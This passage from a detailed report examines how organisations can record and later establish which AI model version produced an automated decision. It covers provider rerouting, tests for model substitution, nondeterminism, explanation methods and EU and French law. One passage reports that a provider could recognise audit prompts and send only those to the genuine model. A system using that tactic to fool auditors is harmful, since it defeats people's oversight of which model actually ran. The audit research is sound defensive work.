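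Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, stores the requested model, the model that answered, and the chain of handovers for each answer that came from a fallback. It leaves the chain empty when a turn went directly to the second model. According to Inspect's documentation, the response omits the category of the original refusal, but Anthropic's documentation lists that category in the fallback block. Anthropic may have added the field after UK AISI wrote its page. An office that keeps the complete response can check whether the category is there.

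### Rerouting at OpenAI

OpenAI has also substituted models for safety reasons. According to its *Cyber Safety* page, automated monitors check requests to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, for signs of suspicious security work and send high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expects this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gives no figure, and it acknowledges that the monitors sometimes flag legitimate work. When it wrote the page, only a test version of its command-line program showed users a notice of the switch, although OpenAI promised notices in all its programs within days. The request logs did record which model had answered.

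In *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on a programmers' forum, a subscriber describes working with GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning and finding it slower and different in the afternoon. The subscriber then turned on detailed logging, and an entry from 12 February 2026, at 20:41 UTC, lists the served model as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". This is good evidence about that one response, but the subscriber could only guess why the model had changed. Logs started after a user notices a problem don't show which model produced earlier answers.

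A provider can also refuse requests outright. On its direct service, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access after suspicious security traffic, and requests then return an error with the code "cyber_policy". The error interrupts the customer's work but leaves no answer that someone could later attribute to the wrong model.

ChatGPT automatically chooses between models, and that choice can fail. Willison quotes an announcement of 8 August 2025, during the launch of GPT-5, in which OpenAI said that the "autoswitcher" had been broken for much of the previous day and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. Knowing that OpenAI had released GPT-5 and that users had selected it would not have revealed the fault. OpenAI also promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

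In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a router that moved sensitive or emotional conversations to other models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison that the router switched models for individual messages, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. The Decoder reported that the switch was obvious only to users who asked. Subscribers could not turn the router off, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

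Asking the chatbot which model gave an earlier answer is a poor substitute for a record. The system routes each message separately, so a neutral question about the model could go to the default model even though a different one had answered the earlier, sensitive message. A caseworker who wanted to know which model had advised her would need its name saved with that answer.

### A dated name at Google

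Google had also redirected "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25" before the June 2025 redirection mentioned earlier. On 6 May 2025, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025) announced a new version of the model. Near the end, it added that the March version "now points to" the one dated 05-06, so customers did not need to do anything. A customer's deployment log would have contained the March name both before and after that day.

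In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, customers complained that a dated name should always refer to one version. Others replied that Google had warned users that preview models could change. One developer requested the March model and showed a response whose version field read "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06". Another had spent hours looking for an error in their own code before learning that requests for the March model were being redirected to the May one. That developer would have found the cause sooner by comparing the version field, which was correct from the start, with the requested name.

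The announcement did not make clear which model names and platforms it covered. In *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), a user reported on 7 May that the change was not in place, citing a response that still contained the March model's name. But that name, "gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25", was experimental, and a poster in the longer thread found that Google had not redirected it.

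The same poster tested the preview names on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. The March and May names gave different outputs, which suggests that the March name still reached the March model on Vertex while it reached the May model on Google's other service. This difference alone is weak evidence, because the same model can give different outputs even with a fixed seed. The poster also found that the experimental and preview names for March gave identical outputs, which is harder to attribute to chance. Nobody outside Google could confirm the result. If the poster is right, an office would have needed to record the platform as well as the model name to know which version it had called.

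### Services between the customer and the model

When an office buys a model through another company, that company can also redirect requests. On 20 July 2026 the code-hosting company GitHub (2026) reported that the upstream provider of GPT-5.3-Codex was returning errors, and that "traffic continues to be automatically rerouted". The notice does not give the destination. GitHub may have switched to another supplier of the same model, which would change only the servers, or to a different model. A customer who had recorded the served model for each request could check whether the model changed, provided that GitHub passed on the correct name.

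A provider's usage records can fail to establish which model ran. In *Codex Analytics shows GPT-5.4 for most turns*, a customer reports that their settings file named GPT-5.5 and that they had never selected GPT-5.4, but OpenAI's usage page attributed most of the month's 8,558 turns to GPT-5.4. The customer asked whether OpenAI had rerouted the requests or the page had counted them wrongly. Monthly totals cannot show which happened, but the names of the models that served a few hundred of those turns probably could.

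## Tests of hosted models and of decisions run again later

In most of these incidents, someone could identify the model because a response or a log contained its name. Suppose the benefits office saved neither. In November it has only the outcome, "stop", and a copy of the claimant's file. It could test whether the provider's model has changed since March, run the file again, or ask its current system to explain the decision. Researchers have tried all three, usually for reasons unrelated to record-keeping.

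### Comparing answers from two dates or two hosts

An endpoint is the address at which a provider offers a model. To audit one, researchers send it prompts and compare the answers with a reference, such as answers they collected earlier or answers from their own copy of the model's weights.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* One task had 1,000 questions asking whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 had stopped writing out the steps the prompt asked for, and it almost always answered "composite". Half the numbers were prime, so always answering "composite" would score 50%.

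In a second task, counting numbers with a certain arithmetic property, 67.6% of GPT-4's final answers differed between the March and June versions. OpenAI had dated the two versions separately, so the study compared two snapshots and could not show whether either snapshot had changed over time.

In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin checked whether hosting companies were serving the models they named. They chose four Llama models because Meta publishes the weights, so they could run the models themselves. For each prompt, they collected ten continuations from an endpoint and ten from Meta's weights, then counted how often two texts had the same character in the same position. If texts from one source resemble each other more than they resemble texts from the other, the sources probably differ. Of 31 endpoints at nine companies, 11 differed from Meta's weights at both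 of the numerical precisions the researchers treated as normal.

Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would affect the output. Together AI's endpoints passed every test, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded that company. The results describe those services in the summer of 2024. A flagged endpoint was not necessarily worse, because the measured distance was only moderately related to accuracy on programming problems.

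### Substitution that affects only some requests

A provider might send only a few requests to a cheaper model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several detection methods against a provider that wants to hide a substitution:

- They trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its quantised version, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than a coin toss.
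- They asked models to identify themselves. The answers gave the family and the developer, but gave the size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. An instruction telling the model that it was a different one often changed even the family name.
- They applied the test by Gao and colleagues to a mixture of answers. With 20% of answers from a quantised model, the test raised an alarm about as often as it would have for an honest provider.

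Honest providers also differ from each other because they choose their own temperature, standing instructions and other settings. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that allows for this. The test measures how surprising each answer is according to the claimed model and finds the single temperature that best fits the whole batch. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising, and raises an alarm if there are more than honest configurations produce.

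The researchers collected 143,955 answers from commercial endpoints. At each of the 26 endpoints they classed as honest and ordinary, at most 6.9% of audits raised a false alarm. To measure detection, they mixed genuine answers with known proportions of answers from other models. The table gives the chance of an alarm when the claimed model was Qwen3.8-27B and answers were at most 30 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

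| Substitute | Share of answers from it | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release | 5% | 6% | 9% | 17% |
| | 10% | 19% | 33% | 62% |
| | 25% | 40% | 73% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another company's model | 5% | 52% | 76% | 96% |
| | 10% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| | 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The test is good at detecting a different company's model but much worse at detecting the previous release of the same model, which is the more relevant case for an office trying to tell two versions apart. When the researchers accessed that release through its developer's own platform and allowed longer answers, the chance of an alarm never exceeded 7%, even with 25% substitution and 400 requests.

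These figures also show that a single answer is weak evidence of which model produced it. The short-answer audits of Qwen3.8-27B raised an alarm only when more than 7 of 200 answers were surprising. At 10% substitution, about 20 of the 200 came from the other model. When that model was the previous release, the audit raised an alarm only a third of the time. In the other two thirds, at most 7 answers were surprising, so most of the substituted ones looked ordinary. *API-TAIL* calls partial substitution "invisible in any single response".

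The test can also raise an alarm when an endpoint adds its own standing instructions. It flagged one such endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones. The test also needs the claimed model's weights, so an outsider cannot use it on a closed model.

Auditors can also compare an agent's tool choices. *AgentProv* (2026) records which tool a model chooses in response to fixed prompts and measures the squared distance between two sets of frequencies. If a model consulted the payroll register in 70% of runs and the claim form in 30% in March, and each in 50% by November, the distance would be 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Such a change could matter more to a claimant than a change of wording, but the method still compares two collections of runs.

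### One test, step by step

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper and more sensitive test for endpoints that return log probabilities. Before writing each token, a model gives every possible token a probability, and these endpoints return the logarithms of the highest ones. A log probability of −0.50, for example, means a probability of about 61%.

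The test works as follows:

1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token, together with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens.
2. Repeat the request N times in each of the two periods to be compared.
3. For each token, average its log probability in each period.
4. Take the absolute difference between each token's two averages, then average these differences over all n tokens. In symbols, S = (1/n) Σ |ā₁ − ā₂|, where ā₁ and ā₂ are one token's averages in the first and second periods.
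5. Mix all the requests together, divide them at random into two groups of N, and calculate S again. Do this many times.
6. Find the share of random divisions in which S is at least as large as the original value. This share is the p-value. If it is very small, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

In an example with one token and four requests in each period, the March values are −0.50, −0.52, −0.49 and −0.51, and the November values are −0.58, −0.60, −0.57 and −0.59. The averages are −0.505 and −0.585, so S is 0.08. There are 70 ways to divide eight values into two groups of four. Only the original division and the same division with the groups swapped give a difference of 0.08 or more, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 2.9%. At the common 5% limit, the office would conclude that something had changed.

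In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of additional training. At GPT-4.1's price, checking an endpoint every hour would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They used a stricter rule than the p-value, so they probably missed smaller changes. They asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, although one said it makes changes regularly.

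If the benefits office's endpoint changed at this average rate, and changes happened independently, the chance of at least one change between March and November would be about 44%. The average may be wrong for this office, since 34 of the 37 changes affected models with published weights. The researchers found no changes at OpenAI in 6.9 endpoint-years of monitoring. With no changes observed, a rough 95% upper limit on the rate is three divided by the observation time, or 0.43 a year. At that upper limit, the chance of a change in eight months would be 25%.

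This test needs log probabilities collected in March, so the office cannot wait until November to begin it. It also needs an endpoint that returns log probabilities. OpenRouter resells access to many models, but only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through it returned them. The test also cannot distinguish a new model from new chips or new serving software.

### Variation behind an unchanged name

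OpenAI's older interface returns a "system_fingerprint" code, which OpenAI says identifies the configuration that served the request. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They sent the same prompt every time from one account to six model names, four of them dated snapshots, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed.

No model name returned the same code every time. The most stable, "gpt-4o-2024-05-13", returned 37 different codes, and the alias "gpt-4.1" returned 223. The most common code for each name accounted for between 7.2% and 18.8% of its requests. The chance that two random requests to the same name return the same code cannot exceed that share, so it was at most 18.8% for any name.

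OpenAI does not document exactly what the code covers. A new code might mean only a different group of servers, with no visible effect on the answers, so 223 codes are not evidence of 223 models. The codes do show that a dated model name can refer to more than one server configuration, and that an auditor who calls the endpoint today will probably reach a different configuration from the one that handled a given request in March.

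The code might have been useful if the office had saved it in March. In the survey, the alias "gpt-4o" shared 121 codes with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots, so an investigator with a saved code and a survey from the same weeks could probably have told which snapshot was behind the alias. OpenAI now marks the code's field as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer interface.

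### From an endpoint to one past request

An audit result describes a set of requests as a whole. Suppose a perfect audit in March had found that 10% of requests went to a second model. Without other information, the office could say only that there was a 10% chance that the second model had handled the claimant's request. An audit in November would be weaker evidence, because the office would also have to assume that the share was the same in March.

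The office can better identify which version produced an output if it kept the exact input and output and can still run both candidate versions. Suppose it hosts the model itself, and on 4 March the old version handled 90% of requests and the new one 10%. It runs the claimant's input through both and finds that the new version is 20 times as likely to produce the saved text. This changes the odds from 9 to 1 in favour of the old version to 20 to 9 in favour of the new one, a probability of about 69%. A longer or more distinctive text could show conclusively which version produced it.

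If the office saved only the word "stop", this method is almost useless. The old version might propose a stop in 95% of runs with this file and the new one in 97%, so a stop would be only 1.02 times as likely with the new version as with the old.

These calculations assume the provider is honest. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore recommend that auditors keep some of their prompts secret, change them over time, and make their requests look like ordinary traffic.

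### Running the same request again

Even if the office knows which snapshot it used, has the full input, and can still call the model, running the same input again at temperature zero often gives different text. The text should be the same, because at temperature zero a model always chooses its most probable next token.

One reason is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives the example of adding 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰. If the computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ first, rounding removes the 0.1 and the result is 0. If it adds the two large numbers first, they cancel and the result is 0.1.

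In a September 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab attributes most of the variation in language models' results to the server's load. It argues that the variation rarely comes from parallel parts of a chip finishing at unpredictable times, which many engineers thought was the cause. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect how the software groups its additions. The last digits of the claimant's result may therefore depend on how many other customers were using the server at that moment, and the office cannot recreate those conditions.

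A tiny rounding difference can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. If "stop" comes out ahead in one run and "ask" in the next, the texts diverge because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the following one. If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of changing this way, the chance that a 500-token answer changes somewhere is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%.

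Experiments have found this variation under several conditions:

- Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs, a result that Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) repeats.
- Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changed the batch size and the number and type of chips while small models answered at temperature zero. One reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9%, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens.
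- Cai and colleagues compared several hosting services with their own copies of Llama-3 8B and Gemma-2 9B on 100 prompts. With each service always choosing the most probable token, its outputs never exactly matched the local ones.
- Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025. The log probabilities it returned moved up and down around steady averages.
- Serving software can have the same effect. *API-TAIL* cites experiments from 2026 by Pape, Evertz and Schönherr in which different serving programs gave different outputs from the same weights and settings.

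Outputs can differ in wording and still give the same decision. Most of the 80 outputs may have contained the same facts, and a benefits proposal with three possible outcomes will vary less than a page of prose. The office would have to measure how often the decision changes in its own cases.

Repeated runs can show how much a model's proposals vary, which a record of one run cannot. If the office runs the March input 100 times and always gets "stop", the rule of three used above puts the chance of any other proposal below about 3%. The office could then reasonably tell the claimant that chance had little to do with the proposal. If 60 runs give "stop" and 40 give "ask for payslips", she may have lost the payment because of the model's inconsistency. But these results are relevant only if the office knows which model and input to use.

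### Making outputs repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to rewrite the arithmetic routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" routines, all 1,000 outputs matched. They are slower because the software can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. Morph, which sells models for editing code, puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34%. That is a vendor's figure, and the overhead will depend on the model, the chips and the traffic.

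An office that runs its own model could use the slower routines for decisions and the faster ones for its other work. A customer of a hosted model can do this only if the provider offers the slower routines. In either case, the weights, serving software and type of chip must stay the same, or the order of the arithmetic may change anyway. The operator would also have to keep the old installation working for as long as claimants can bring appeals.

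Repeatable output is most useful for checking a record. The office can run the recorded version again and compare the result with the saved text, but only if the file names the version and contains the full input and output. An exact match over several hundred tokens would be very unlikely if the record were wrong. A mismatch would show that the record had left something out.

A provider could also prove at the time which model it ran. Some chips can run software in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and sign a statement of which program and weights are inside. The statement does not explain the model's decision. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on one Nvidia H100 chip running Llama-3 8B. With 64 requests at once, total output fell by about 3%, and the first token took 16% longer to arrive. Ristea and Mavroudis consider such signatures the stronger option where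 a provider might have a reason to hide a change. They note, however, that the provider has to take part and that most of the supporting systems do not yet exist. The customer must also keep the signed statement with the answer.

### Explanations computed on a different version

Some automated decisions come from a model that turns a few numbers into a risk score. Two methods are commonly used to explain such a score.

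A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the person's data that would have reversed the outcome, such as "with two late forms instead of four, the office would have paid you". Software searches for the smallest or easiest change that moves the score across the threshold. The result depends on how the software measures the size of a change and which facts it treats as changeable. It should treat age as fixed, for example, because the person can't change it.

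A feature attribution divides a score among the facts that went into it. Shapley values are a widely used kind. To calculate them, software starts with reference values, often those of an average person, and replaces them one at a time with the applicant's own. It records how much the score changes at each replacement, repeats this for every possible order, and averages the changes for each fact. In a model that adds up weighted facts, the order makes no difference, and each fact contributes its weight × (the applicant's value − the reference value).

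Suppose the benefits office uses a simple model to score new applications and refuses any that score 10 or more. Version A of the model gives 2 points for each hundred of undeclared monthly earnings and 1 point for each late form. Version B gives 1 point for each hundred and 2 points for each late form. Assume both versions make the right decision equally often. One applicant has undeclared earnings of 400 a month and four late forms. The average person has undeclared earnings of 100 a month and one late form.

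| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's score | 2×4 + 1×4 = 12 | 1×4 + 2×4 = 12 |
| Average person's score | 2×1 + 1×1 = 3 | 1×1 + 2×1 = 3 |
| Contribution of earnings | 2×(4−1) = 6 | 1×(4−1) = 3 |
| Contribution of late forms | 1×(4−1) = 3 | 2×(4−1) = 6 |
| Main reason for refusal | Undeclared earnings | Late forms |

Both versions refuse the applicant with a score of 12, so neither the outcome nor the score shows which one ran. If version A made the decision and the office later uses version B to explain it, the office will tell the applicant that late forms were the main reason, although undeclared earnings counted twice as much. The applicant would then get the wrong reasons, even where the law requires the actual ones.

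The advice would also be wrong, because an applicant who followed one version's explanation could be refused by the other. With undeclared earnings of 250, the applicant would score 9 under version A and qualify, but would score 10.5 under version B and be refused. With two late forms, the applicant would score 8 under version B and qualify, but would score exactly 10 under version A and be refused.

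An attribution can change even when the model stays the same. Suppose that by November the average person has three late forms instead of one, and the office explains a version B decision from March using November's averages. The contribution of earnings is still 3, but that of late forms falls from 6 to 2×(4−3) = 2, so undeclared earnings become the main reason. The office therefore has to keep the reference values as well as the model. When there are too many facts to try every order, software usually samples some orders at random, so two calculations can also differ slightly.

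In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) retrained neural networks after small changes, such as different random starting weights or the removal of one training example. Counterfactuals, which are changes to a person's data that would alter the model's decision, often worked for one network but failed for another. Choosing larger changes to the data, a remedy suggested by earlier work on simpler models, did not reliably help.

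Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, compared Shapley values from models that performed about equally well on three risk-assessment datasets. The models could give inconsistent or contradictory explanations for the same person, even when they made the same prediction. So showing that a new version of a model makes the same decisions as the old one is not enough to justify using the new version to explain the old one's decisions.

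These studies used models with a fixed list of input facts. For a language model, the office could run a kind of counterfactual test by removing the payslip from the file and seeing whether the proposal changes. It would need the March version of the model, the March input, and many runs with and without the payslip, because a single change of answer might be due to chance. If the model proposed "stop" in 98 of 100 runs with the payslip and 20 of 100 without it, the payslip clearly affected that model's proposals. This would be better evidence than the model's own explanation.

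### What no later test recovers

For the claimant whose payment stopped on 4 March, the office's options in November depend on what it kept.

| Missing fact | What the office could try | What it would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Served model and version | Compare the saved text with each candidate version | Which version ran, if only the outcome survives or a candidate is no longer available |
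| Exact input | Rebuild it from the case file, old instructions and old guidance | Whether the software sent that text, in that order, with those documents |
| Settings and provider's configuration code | Look up the office's defaults for that date | Any change for this request, and the servers that handled it |
| Output | Run the input again | Which of the possible answers the caseworker received |
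| Score, threshold and reference values | Calculate them again with an archived model | Whether these were the values used, if the model, data or averages have changed |

Most of the later tests need the exact input and output. With both, the office can compare candidate versions, measure how consistent the model is, and find out which documents affected the proposal. The office also needs a record of the version, because two versions can produce the same text for different reasons. An office that runs a scoring model itself should also archive the model, or calculate and save the explanation at the time of the decision.

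None of these tests can show what was on the caseworker's screen. The software could have shortened the proposal, hidden a warning or displayed a confidence figure.

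## What laws and courts require an explanation to contain

The provisions below require the benefits office to give facts about the decision, such as the data behind it, the main reasons for it or the part that software played. None requires the office to tell the claimant which model version handled her case. The office can state the required facts in November only if it saved them in March. Lawmakers have mostly not specified which fields to store, so an organisation has to infer them from what it must be able to state.

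### The procedure "actually applied"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Article 15(1)(h) entitles someone subject to such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to information about the decision's significance and likely consequences. The controller, which is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must provide this information.

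In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide what that phrase covers. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness as too low. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic. The agency had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it argued in court that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold the rest. It lost in October 2019. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, the City of Vienna refused because it thought the agency had done enough, although the agency had disclosed nothing more since the ruling.

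The information CK did receive appeared to contradict the decision. It described her credit standing as very good, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month.

The Viennese court hearing her case appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that the agency should disclose:

- the personal data that it had turned into factors, such as her date of birth and address
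- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that it had given her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted a list of the scores the agency had produced with the same calculation rule in the six months before and the six months after hers. The agency could compile that list only if it knew which rule had produced each score that year, so the expert was in effect assuming that it recorded the version used for each operation.

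The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that CK had a right to an explanation, in a concise and intelligible form, of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how. Neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not easily follow either. The Court also held that the complexity of the processing does not excuse a controller from explaining it.

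Because the judgment uses the words "actually applied", the controller must be able to establish which procedure ran. An office that explained one scoring model's decision by running another, as in the earlier example, would describe a procedure that it had not applied. The judgment contains nothing about model versions or logs, so this requirement is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

The Court said the Viennese court could accept an explanation of the extent to which a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. This kind of explanation, the counterfactual described earlier, suits someone who wants to know what to correct or contest. The controller can produce one only if it has the input values, the threshold and the version that made the decision.

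The Court dealt separately with the contradiction between the two results. If the agency had never shown CK the profile it produced for the phone company, she could obtain it through her right of access to her data. If the two results really differed, the agency also had to explain how it had reached the one used against her. It could do so reliably only if it had kept the score it sent to the phone company and the rule that produced it, though this is again an inference.

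### Trade secrets and deleted records

The Court held that a controller who believes a full explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

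The benefits office could face this problem if its provider treats its standing instructions or routing rules as secret. The GDPR empowers authorities to obtain the information they need from the controller and from its processor, a company that handles data on the controller's behalf. But if the provider deleted the March request after 30 days and the office never saved it, the authority will have no copy to examine in November.

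*Rijkeboer* (2009), decided under the law that preceded the GDPR, supports inferring a duty to store records from a right of access. After one year, the city of Rotterdam deleted its records of who had received a resident's data, but it kept the data themselves for much longer. The same Court held that the right of access extends to the past, and that the one-year limit was not a fair balance unless longer storage would burden the city excessively. By analogy, an office that keeps a claimant's file for years but deletes the details of an automated decision within weeks would have to justify the difference.

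The analogy has limits, since *Rijkeboer* was about recipients of data and not about the logic of a decision. The GDPR also requires organisations to delete personal data that they no longer need. It therefore supports keeping the record of a decision for as long as someone may reasonably challenge it, but not keeping every log indefinitely.

### Whether the caseworker's approval removes the right

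Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but here a caseworker pressed "approve". If the caseworker really examined the case, the office can argue that the claimant has no right under Article 15(1)(h). The claimant would still have a right to her personal data and, if the data came from someone else, to any available information about their source.

The argument is weaker if the caseworker only confirmed what the model proposed. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when the company receiving it draws strongly on it. The claimant could argue by the same reasoning that the model's proposal was the real decision. Guidelines by European data protection authorities, which the Court also relied on in CK's case, require human involvement to be more than token and to come from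 someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome.

So the office needs evidence about the approval even to find out which rules apply. An approval rate would not be enough, because if caseworkers accepted 4,980 of 5,000 proposed stops, they may have been approving without reading, or the proposals may nearly always have been right. The office would have to know what information this caseworker had, whether she opened the evidence and whether she could have refused. Under the GDPR, controllers must be able to show that they comply, so missing evidence is likely to count against the office.

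A public body also has to check laws other than the GDPR for some safeguards. Article 22 guarantees human intervention and a chance to contest automated decisions based on a contract or consent. When a law authorises the decision, as it might for benefits, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, applies to decisions in which a human takes part. It covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask the organisation to explain clearly how the system contributed to the outcome and what the "main elements" of the decision were.

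Annex III of the Act lists these high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits. The system that proposed stopping the claimant's payment fits this description whether or not the caseworker studied the proposal. To explain the system's role, the office would have to know what the model proposed, what the caseworker could see and what she did with it. The article requires the explanation, but the need to store those facts is again an inference.

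BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. BEUC is a federation of consumer organisations that campaigned for Article 86, so this is its position, not settled law. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, the right is likely to have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR's, partly because it covers only high-risk systems. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. It is probably most useful in cases like this one, where a person approved the outcome and the GDPR right is open to dispute.

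It is less clear when the right under Article 86 begins. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). For Annex III systems, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the Act's logging duties, to 2 December 2027. This is narrower than the delay of the high-risk rules that the press has often reported. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Omnibus neither amends it nor lists it among the postponed provisions. The Act's general starting date remains 2 August 2026, the date that the Austrian social ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0* (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave for Article 86 before the amendment.

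On a plain reading, then, the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. Three points could still keep it out of this claimant's reach:

- The postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) describes them. An office could argue that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply.
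- Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the Chapter III date only if their design later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The office's software was in use by February 2026, so it may benefit from this exemption.
- The office stopped the payment on 4 March, before the general starting date, and Article 86 does not address requests about earlier decisions.

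No court appears to have ruled on these points. The claimant would do better to rely on the GDPR and national law. An office designing its records now should expect Article 86 to apply to them eventually.

### The French list

French administrative law is more specific about content. Under Article L311-3-1 of the code on relations between the public and the administration, an authority must tell people when it has based an individual decision about them on an algorithm, and must explain the processing if they ask. The Assemblée nationale's *Amendement no 10* (2018), a government amendment to the data protection bill, explains that the article covers decisions based on algorithmic processing and "pas seulement" (not only) those based solely on it. A stop that a caseworker approved would therefore be covered.

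Article R311-3-1-2 lists four items that the person can request. Etalab's *Webinaire algorithmes* (2020), a presentation by the French government's open-data team, sets them out. The first column of this table gives the legal requirement, the second applies it to the benefits case with invented figures, and the third gives the records that the office would need, which the article does not specify.

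| What the claimant can request | What the office might tell her | What it must have stored |
|---|---|---|
| The degree and manner in which the algorithm contributed to the decision | The software proposed the stop and a caseworker approved it | The proposal, and what the caseworker saw and did |
| The data processed and their sources | Earnings of 600 a month, from the payroll register | The value and the register entry as they stood on 4 March |
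| The parameters and their weighting, applied to her situation | An earnings limit of 400, and a risk score of 0.83 against a threshold of 0.80 | The guidance, instructions, threshold and scoring model in use that day |
| The operations that the processing carried out | The software searched the register, compared the entry with her declaration and proposed a stop | The steps that the harness ran and the results that its tools returned |

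The item on weighting is easy to satisfy for a scoring model that adds up a few facts, but a language model has no readable weight for "undeclared earnings". Its billions of internal numbers are also called weights, but she would learn nothing from a list of them. The office could instead compare runs with and without the register entry, as in the payslip test described earlier. It is uncertain whether a French court would accept such a test as a statement of weighting.

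The consequences of failing to comply vary. Etalab explains that, since 1 July 2020, a fully automated decision has been void if it lacks the explicit notice that an algorithm was involved. A missing record of the parameters does not void the decision. The French government's *Décret n° 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017) treats a month of silence as a refusal when someone asks for the rules behind a decision. An office that spent two months reconstructing a configuration before replying would already have legally refused the request.

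Data protection law can apply on top of these duties, according to a report hosted by Vie publique, the French government's public information site. Of all these texts, Article 47 of the French data protection act comes closest to requiring version tracking. For fully automated administrative decisions, it requires the controller to keep control of the algorithmic processing "et de ses évolutions" (and of its changes), so that the controller can explain in detail how it handled the person's case. An office that calls a model by an alias would struggle to claim such control.

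In *Transparence des algorithmes publics*, a written question to the health minister, the French member of parliament Paula Forteza asked how the national family benefits fund was applying Article L311-3-1. The right had been in statute since 2016, and she asked after the rule on void decisions took effect in July 2020.

### The principal reasons for refusing credit

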